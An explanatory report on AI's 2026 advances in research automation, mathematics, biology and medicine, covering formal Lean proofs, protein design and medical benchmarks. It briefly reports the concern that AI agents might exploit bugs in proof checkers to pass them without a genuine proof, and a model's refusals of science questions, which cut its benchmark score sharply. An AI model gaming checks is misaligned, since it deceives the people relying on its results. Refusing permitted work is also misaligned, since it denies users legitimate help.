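Supporters also reply that the process does not need a single "self" that improves. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes many specialised tools that each automate part of research, and still treats full automation of research tasks as a matter of time. In response to the charge of hype, Toner and colleagues say that private conversations, including some at their workshop, confirmed that AI use inside the laboratories was real and widespread.

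Some opponents of the AI companies believe their claims. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that Anthropic's charts showed AI research moving closer to full autonomy, and called the effort probably the worst idea in human history. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, where "leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Aguirre has no obvious reason to promote Anthropic's shares, but he relies on the company's figures, so his agreement does not independently confirm them.

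### The disputed questions

The supporters and the sceptics disagree on five questions of fact:

1. How broad are the gains? Some supporters expect models that excel at AI research to do well in other professions too, while sceptics expect each profession to need its own data and years of adaptation.
2. Has AI progress become faster? A steady rise in ability, however impressive, would fit Lambert's forecast better than Amodei's account of a sharp acceleration since the summer of 2026.
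3. Which parts of AI research can AI do? The main disagreement is over choosing questions, judging ideas and recognising when an approach has failed.
4. How large is the overall speed-up at the laboratories? Supporters think the gain is already large, while sceptics expect compute, training time and human decisions to absorb much of it.
5. Does each speed-up help to cause another? If bottlenecks dominate, successive gains should shrink. In an intelligence explosion they would grow.

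## Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI's rapid gains extend beyond programming. In July 2025 the best models were solving contest problems for teenagers. By November 2026 they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

### From contests to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of them, enough for a gold medal. Olympiad problems are hard, but the people who set them know that each has a solution a talented student can find in a few hours.

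Epoch AI designed a harder benchmark, FrontierMath, for which mathematicians wrote hundreds of new problems. The problems range from advanced undergraduate exercises to questions that could take a specialist days. Each has a definite answer, such as a large whole number, that is difficult to guess and easy for a program to check. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the problems in the three easier tiers and about 15% of those in the hardest.

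FrontierMath problems have known answers, but in 2026 models began to settle questions that no one had answered. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces how quickly the questions became more important. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known conjecture about points on a plane. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on a rival proof, called this a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

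A month later, OpenAI released 372 results at once. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation method is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history.

### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

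The May result concerned a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Among *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A straight row with unit gaps gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, because the same distance occurs in many directions. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, even 1.001, the number of pairs would stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* is large enough.

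An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture. For some fixed exponent c > 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^c pairs exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in May that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches volume near each point. If it is never zero, the map never sends two sufficiently close points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map could not merge distant points either, so that another polynomial map could always undo it. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable model had produced a counterexample in three dimensions:

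*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),  *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),  2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) shows in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the Jacobian determinant of *F* equals −2 everywhere, yet *F* sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last component at the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. No map can send one point back to three places, so *F* has no inverse. The conjecture also fails in every higher dimension, since one can add variables that *F* leaves unchanged. It remains open in two dimensions.

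Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The determinant could have had up to 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which had to cancel, while each component of a general map of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example. People later explained geometrically why it works, and Tao wrote his own explanation with fewer apparent coincidences.

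### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Their spacing looks irregular, but a smooth formula estimates how many there are below a given number. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula's estimate is about 130 too high. Bernhard Riemann linked such errors to the zeta function. This function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and extends to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some simple cases, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that the real part at these zeros is always 1/2.

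The positions of the zeros limit how wrong the estimate can be. If Riemann was right, the error for primes up to *x* grows roughly like the square root of *x*. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 from Riemann's line. That bound allows an error of about *x*^(7/8). For primes up to 10²⁴, the full hypothesis reduces the possible error from about 10²¹ to about 10¹², ignoring smaller factors.

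On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about primes in regular sequences, such as those ending in 7. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts his months of work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do with little help, because this proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together.

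Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

### What a proof checker establishes

In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, so readers don't need to trust the author or follow the argument to know that a theorem is true. This is much more useful now that models can write proofs faster than people can read them.

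People relying on a proof checked in Lean still need to know which theorem the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code: whether the formal statement means what it should, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it avoids exploiting a bug in the kernel. To illustrate the first, Buzzard gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The statement in the code is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

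*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the Riemann proof passed all four tests within a day. The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a library that experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted it.

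Having several checkers matters because AI has become good at finding bugs in them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in these discoveries in 2026, which raised the worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He responded by building a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

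OpenAI's October release shows why the other questions matter. About 45% of its papers came with Lean code, but for around 38 of 290 theorems, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI also withdrew three papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error.

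Lean code can prove a theorem without showing that the accompanying written proof is correct, because the two may use different arguments. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof.

Computer-checked proofs can also show that software has a particular property for every input of a given kind, while ordinary tests try only a limited number of inputs. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic announced in October that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs using a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

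Formally verifying software used to take a lot of labor, which is one reason programmers rarely attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Claude's proofs cover only chosen properties of each library, so we can't infer from the number of libraries how much human work the proofs replaced. But the proofs do show that skill at formal proof has practical uses.

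### Why mathematics improved so fast

The most likely reason for AI's progress in mathematics is that computers can check so much of it, which suits reinforcement learning. The proof checker Lean can pick out the one correct proof among a hundred attempts, so a fluent but wrong proof gets no reward. Problems with a single correct answer, like those in FrontierMath, can provide the same kind of training signal without a formal proof.

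Automatic checking also helps after training, because agents can safely build on one another's results. Anthropic reports that in August a team of Claude agents produced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The agents wrote intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People sometimes commented on priorities, but they wrote no mathematics, and their only Lean code was one line stating the theorem. Without automatic checking, an early mistake could have spoiled days of later work.

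A model can try thousands of mathematical ideas as fast as its chips allow, without waiting for a chemical reaction or recruiting patients. Medicine and law mostly lack the quick, automatic checks that mathematics has, so rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence that they will advance equally fast.

The skills seem to extend beyond problems that a program can check. The Olympiad models wrote their solutions in ordinary language, and more than half of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean code. It is unclear how much further the skills extend. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

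### What people still do

Many mathematicians say they want more from mathematics than proofs. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the goal is understanding, and that understanding cannot be separated from usefulness because people who lack it do not know what to ask. If he is right, mathematicians would still have to work out which questions matter, even if a machine could answer all of them.

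In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) says that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain what is new and to credit earlier ideas, and accuses OpenAI of neglecting both in October. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, called OpenAI's paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

A poorly explained solution can even do harm. In early September, just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated answer to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He saw little practical value in the answer alone, since engineers already simulate fluids well, and thought much of the value was in the ideas mathematicians would develop while looking for it.

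In November 2026, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He put first a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. Second was a stronger Navier–Stokes result by Alpöge and Buckmaster, whose strategy was clear but whose paper needed more work. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean. All three results are proved, but mathematicians can reuse the ideas in the first far more easily than those in the third.

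People have begun to digest the Riemann proof, with AI doing some of the work. On November 25, Anthropic staff and Claude released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI tools. It is still incomplete, and reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it does not prove. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving good explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned.

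AI is also starting to do some of the creative work that people might hope to keep. According to Moshkovitz, the Unique Games proof introduces a strange new code, the kind of object that people had to design in earlier attempts. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a different result about the zeta function while trying. These results suggest that models can contribute new ideas. Developing a theory that guides other researchers for decades is a much larger task, and it is too early to tell whether any of the 2026 results will lead to one.

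### VP ≠ VNP and P versus NP

Three days after the Riemann announcement, AI solved one of the main problems in theoretical computer science. The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Larger tables have many more products to combine, but the permanent still adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. Mathematicians know shortcuts for computing the determinant of a large table, but no one had found a similar shortcut for the permanent.

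In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. The class VP contains the formulas that can be computed efficiently this way, and the class VNP includes both VP and the permanent. To prove that the two classes differ, it is enough to show that the number of steps needed for an *n*-by-*n* permanent eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰⁰.

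On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean. OpenAI's paper, released about four hours later, also came with a formal proof. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

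*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the exact bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about *n* raised to the power *c*(log *n*)^(1/3) steps, where *c* is a positive constant. This exponent grows with *n*, so the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's bound has 1/4 in place of 1/3, so it is slightly weaker. Both are far below the roughly 2*ⁿ* steps that the best known method takes. If *c* were 1, Anthropic's bound for a table with 3,000 rows would be about nine million steps, whereas 2³⁰⁰⁰ has more than 900 digits. The number of steps actually needed could be anywhere in between.

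VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the more famous conjecture P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose yes answers it can check efficiently when given a suitable proof. The new result does not settle whether P and NP are the same. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) explains that an ordinary computer can also manipulate the individual bits of its input, which might allow a shortcut that addition and multiplication do not. No one has found such a shortcut for the permanent or ruled one out.

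P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and experts disagree about how long it will remain so. In a post on November 25, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He had seen AI solve several major problems in his field within weeks, including one he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009 (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow also believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, published in December, he stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

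Recent forecasts are a reason to doubt long timelines. Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. As late as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

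But success on one famous problem may not carry over to another. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof drew on the full power of modern number theory, whereas complexity theorists have shown that several broad families of existing methods cannot settle P versus NP. In 张's article, Varun Kanade of Oxford says that P versus NP will need new mathematics, and Tom Gur of Cambridge says that the VP ≠ VNP result goes far beyond earlier techniques. AI has therefore found new methods for a closely related problem, which makes Aaronson's optimism more plausible.

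## The natural sciences

Mathematicians can check a proof by computer, but biologists usually have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea is true. AI's record in science therefore has three parts: how well models answer expert questions, how well they do research tasks such as analysing data, and whether their findings hold up in the laboratory. Models do very well on questions with known answers and less consistently on longer research tasks. A few of their findings, mostly in biology, have passed laboratory tests.

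### Expert questions

GPQA, the standard science benchmark of recent years, is now close to saturated. PhD-level experts wrote its multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI calls "Google-proof" because the answers are hard to find with a web search. When the benchmark came out in November 2023, experts scored about 65% in their own fields and GPT-4 scored 39%. In 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset.

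That 93% score depends on how the tester treats refusals. Fable 5 declines some science questions as a safety measure, and the independent tester Vals AI passed those questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The lower figure reflects Anthropic's safety policy more than Fable 5's knowledge of science.

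Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions, leaves more room for improvement. In August 2026 the top score recorded by Artificial Analysis was 55.5%, for Fable 5 with the same substitute model. The exam also covers mathematics and the humanities, so it only partly tests science. It has no standard human baseline, since no one person has the expertise to answer every question.

Neither test looks much like research. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with two kinds of problem in physics, chemistry and biology. Former olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the Olympiad problems. Working scientists wrote the Research problems, which are open-ended pieces of larger projects, and graders give credit for each part of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad problems and 25% on the Research problems.

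The Olympiad scores had risen quickly, from 12% for the older GPT-4o. Progress on the Research problems was less steady. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 tied with GPT-5, while GPT-5.1, released between them, scored about 19%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since, so 25% is no longer a good estimate of what AI can do.

*ScienceArena* (2026) more recently compared models with student competitors, using 13 public science competitions. The best of 14 recent models earned enough points for a medal in several international competitions, but chemistry was still a weakness. The medallists who reviewed the answers found that models more often failed by misreading a figure, getting a molecule's structure wrong or losing track of a long problem than by lacking terminology, which was rarely the cause. These mistakes would matter in a laboratory too,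 where working from the wrong structure would lead a chemist to make the wrong molecule.

### Research tasks

Real research data are messier than exam questions, and someone has to decide how to analyse them. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced BioMysteryBench, a set of real problems in bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. According to *Anthropic's Claude Surpasses PhD Experts in Bioinformatics with BioMysteryBench* (2026), Claude matched PhD-level experts on 76 tasks and did better than panels of scientists on 23 especially hard ones. Anthropic designed that test, but Claude Opus 4.6 also did well on CompBioBench, a test from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, scoring 81% overall and 69% on the hardest questions.

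Agents have more trouble when a task has many steps. Claude Opus 4.7 had the top overall score, 58.0%, in spring 2026 on AstaBench, a benchmark of scientific work run by the research institute Ai2 (Ai2, 2026). Ai2 also describes an agent that often completed 60–70% of the required steps but still failed to finish the task.

Small errors add up in this kind of work. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish only about 35% of such tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time will finish about 90%. A modest gain in reliability could therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, even if it learns no new science.

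Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a smaller task, interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data. Chemists use NMR to check that they have made the right compound. The instrument produces a series of peaks, each from one or more hydrogen atoms, and a chemist matches the peaks to the proposed structure. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files for one routine sample from a contract laboratory.

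Claude produced a table of 18 peaks and suggested that four broad ones came from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It proposed the standard check of adding heavy water to see whether those peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already done this. Given the data from that test, Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had, which matched the laboratory's conclusion. In a separate analysis of the sample's purity, Claude got 96.4% and the laboratory got 96.33%.

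The NMR analysis took Claude 23 minutes. Anthropic says a chemist typically needs 30 to 60 minutes to analyse a sample by hand, but this laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on processing per NMR spectrum. The laboratory took four days to finish its report, partly because its chemists handle one molecule at a time and have other work. Claude may therefore shorten the wait for results more than it reduces chemists' labour. One sample is also too few to estimate how often Claude would get such an analysis wrong.

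### Proteins that bind

In the same publication, Anthropic reports a much larger test, in which Claude designed small proteins called minibinders. Each is meant to work as many drugs do, by attaching to a chosen target protein, and a laboratory can test whether it attaches.

Anthropic's staff chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens. After that, they approved access requests, kept the computers running and ordered the finished designs, but gave no scientific advice. Claude decided which part of each target to aim at, ran specialised protein-design programs and selected the candidates. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

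| Model and method | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, separate 24-hour sessions for each target | 35.1% |
| Typical design campaign, by Anthropic's estimate | 10–15% |

Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets. None of the 90 designs for the other target, maltose-binding protein, worked, because its smooth surface leaves little for a binder to attach to. Opus 4.8 also found binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation on which several expert groups had failed, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview did not. Anthropic does not know why.

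These are good results, but the table does not show how much better Claude is than a human team. Typical campaigns have different targets and budgets, while Claude could use up to 2,500 chip-hours per target in the separate sessions, which also included two targets that the 48-hour sessions did not. A public competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1 provides a closer comparison. There, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, against 3.7% of the entrants', and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry. But a fair contest would give people and Claude the same tools and computing power.

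The proteins were new, because Anthropic required Claude to check that its designs were original, but the scientific problem was not new. Most of the targets are standard ones with published binders, so Claude could draw on earlier work. Binding is only the first step towards a drug, and Anthropic notes that minibinders are not a standard type of medicine.

### A disputed discovery

A month later, Anthropic announced what looked like a more original finding. Its agents had searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and produced 19 reports for people to read, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026).

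According to one report, an AI agent was reading the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria when it noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

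How the agent found the pattern matters as much as the pattern. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional searches sort DNA by features chosen in advance, so they miss oddities that don't involve those features. Experts can notice such oddities, but they cannot read billions of sequences. If agents can do both, they could find things that neither conventional software nor a small team would.

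The agents' finding suggested that the repeats might produce a set of different RNAs that direct the enzyme. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats do produce distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. This is evidence that the repeats do something. But Constantin reports that the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or works on these RNAs, and no one has shown that ART can edit genes.

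Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) overstated Claude's role by saying that it had "autonomously discovered" the system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company's technical report as saying that in a later phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the discovery more carefully as "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

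Critics also disputed the claim of novelty. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and knew of no published description of ART.

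No public evidence shows that Mestre's work influenced the search, and outsiders cannot yet compare his unpublished findings with Anthropic's. But another biologist, Seth Shipman, also said that many people in the field knew about such systems. The reporting and the technical report support a narrower claim than the one in Anthropic's announcement. Claude found an unusual pattern without being told to look for it, but specialists directed much of the follow-up, and other scientists may well have seen the pattern first.

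MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports some critics' objection to calling AI a discoverer. They argue that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools, and that AI is one of those tools, like the microscope. The comparison is a fair warning about how credit is given, but Claude chose which of several thousand candidates to examine more closely, which a microscope does not do.

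### General and specialised models

AlphaFold, the most famous success of AI in science, is a different kind of system. Built by Google DeepMind, it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned to do this from protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades. It cannot read a paper, decide which protein is worth studying or plan an experiment.

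A general model can attempt all of those tasks, though a specialised one may be far more accurate at its one task. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible" but that Anthropic wanted an AI that works with research teams throughout the scientific process.

AlphaFold therefore shows that AI can excel at an important problem when there are plenty of good data and a clear measure of success. It does not show that frontier models are getting better at many professions. It also does not show that AI progress is speeding itself up, because a better prediction of a protein's shape does not help anyone build the next AlphaFold or the next Claude.

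The minibinder experiment falls between the two. The specialised programs generated the structures and sequences, while Claude chose which programs to run, combined them and judged their output. Human designers use the same kinds of programs, so Claude's success is evidence that a general model can manage them well. But the success also depended partly on the programs themselves, and improving them would help human designers too.

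R&D World quotes Anthropic's Zubair Jandali as saying that Claude, a general model, can now "run the work" of life-science research. Claude largely ran the computing for the minibinders, but people still had to make and test the proteins.

### Why experiments slow things down

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argues that biology is harder for AI than mathematics because each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Slow tests delay a model's learning as well as the checking of its results. A model can learn from thousands of proof attempts in the time a laboratory takes to test one batch of proteins.

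Suppose a team spends six weeks designing proteins and three weeks testing them. If AI cuts the design time to two days, each round takes 23 days instead of 63, which is nearly three times as fast. After that, even instant design would save only two more days. Anthropic says laboratory tests of protein designs still take weeks, so design is no longer the main delay when Claude does it in a day or two.

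AI can still reduce the amount of testing by making better guesses. A laboratory has to test about three designs for each binder it finds at Mythos Preview's best success rate of 35%, compared with seven to ten at the typical rate of 10–15%. Testing fewer designs saves money and materials, and may save whole rounds of testing.

Experiments can also give wrong results. If AI proposed 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 were true, and experiments confirmed 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, the laboratory would have 90 real discoveries and 45 false ones. A third of its apparent successes would be wrong. Repeating the experiments would remove most of the false discoveries if the errors were random, but would not help if something about the sample caused the same error every time.

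Anthropic had a similar problem with a sixteenth target, which it left out of its results. The protein clumped together and stuck to other things, so the company could not tell which designs had really bound to it. The company plans further tests to confirm the success rates for the other 15 targets.

Safety rules limit how much scientists can use the best models. In August 2026, Anthropic was blocking life-science research in its most capable model because the same skills could help someone develop a biological weapon. It was planning an access programme for scientists. Until such programmes exist, laboratories' results with AI may lag well behind what AI companies can achieve internally.

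Robots could remove some of the human labour. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that combines language models with automated reasoning and a laboratory robot called Eve. The system proposes questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and uses the results to refine its ideas. Wik does not name any of its discoveries, so the account is better evidence that AI can take part in the whole research cycle than that the cycle produces important science. Experiments still take time because the yeast has to grow, and the researchers say people are still essential for setting priorities and interpreting the results.

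## Medicine

A laboratory can test within weeks whether a new protein binds to its target. Testing whether AI makes patients healthier takes longer, because most patients recover anyway and researchers must follow thousands of them to detect a difference. Medicine therefore has much more evidence about how well models answer questions than about how those answers affect patients. Frontier models do very well on medical exams, and in some comparisons doctors prefer the models' answers to other doctors' answers. In a Kenyan trial of almost 10,000 patients, a model helped clinicians record better diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial did not show that patients did better.

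### Exams and graded conversations

Medical exams no longer distinguish between the best models. By 2024, leading models usually beat the pass mark of about 60% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on three newer sets of medical knowledge questions and rejected all three as saturated, because the three best models scored at least 85 out of 100 on each.

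OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is closer to ordinary use. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and another model grades each reply using criteria written by doctors. OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5, all released within about 15 months. HealthBench has since stopped being useful, for a different reason from the exams. Nie and colleagues dropped it because the eight models they tested, strong and weak, scored too similarly.

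In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers the questions clinicians ask at work. OpenAI started with 15,079 conversations and kept 525, favouring those its recent models had handled badly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's finding that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system, warns of a possible conflict of interest when a benchmark's developer also sells models.

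Nie and colleagues ran the same benchmark on 22 models. The ten with the best overall results had median scores of 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations. Scores on safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 to 62.5, so a hospital that chose a model by its overall rank could get one that does poorly in this area. OpenAI picked difficult cases for the benchmark and graders give partial credit, so a score of 55 does not mean that nearly half the advice was wrong.

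The newest comparison with doctors, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), tests the free version of ChatGPT. Doctors wrote replies to typical health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A second panel of doctors compared these with models' replies, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above the doctors' and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own product, and doctors do not normally treat patients by writing chat replies. The result is good evidence that the model writes good answers, but the comparison did not involve patients acting on them.

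### Hard cases and patient records

Nie and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 312 difficult cases that doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model saw the patient's history, examination and test results, but not the final diagnosis. It got credit only if it named the right main disease and added no diagnosis that the case did not support. The project's reasoning score averages results on these cases and on HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 58.7 out of 100.

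There was no comparison group of doctors for that score, and because the cases are published, some may have been in the models' training data. The format also makes diagnosis easier, because doctors have already decided which questions to ask and which tests to order, and have left out much of what turned out not to matter.

PhysicianBench tests whether an agent can do more of this work itself. The agent gets an instruction about a patient, looks up what it needs in a simulated record system, takes any actions required and documents them. The benchmark has 100 cases with 670 checkpoints in total, and the agent succeeds in a case only if it passes every checkpoint for that case. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 62% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 46%.

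Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the individual checkpoints and failed an average of 1.6 in each case it got wrong, so most of its failures were slips in otherwise sound work. Across the ten leading models, the median failure rate was 17.4% for carrying out actions and 12.8% for clinical reasoning, which suggests that the models had difficulty with execution as well as with knowing what to do.

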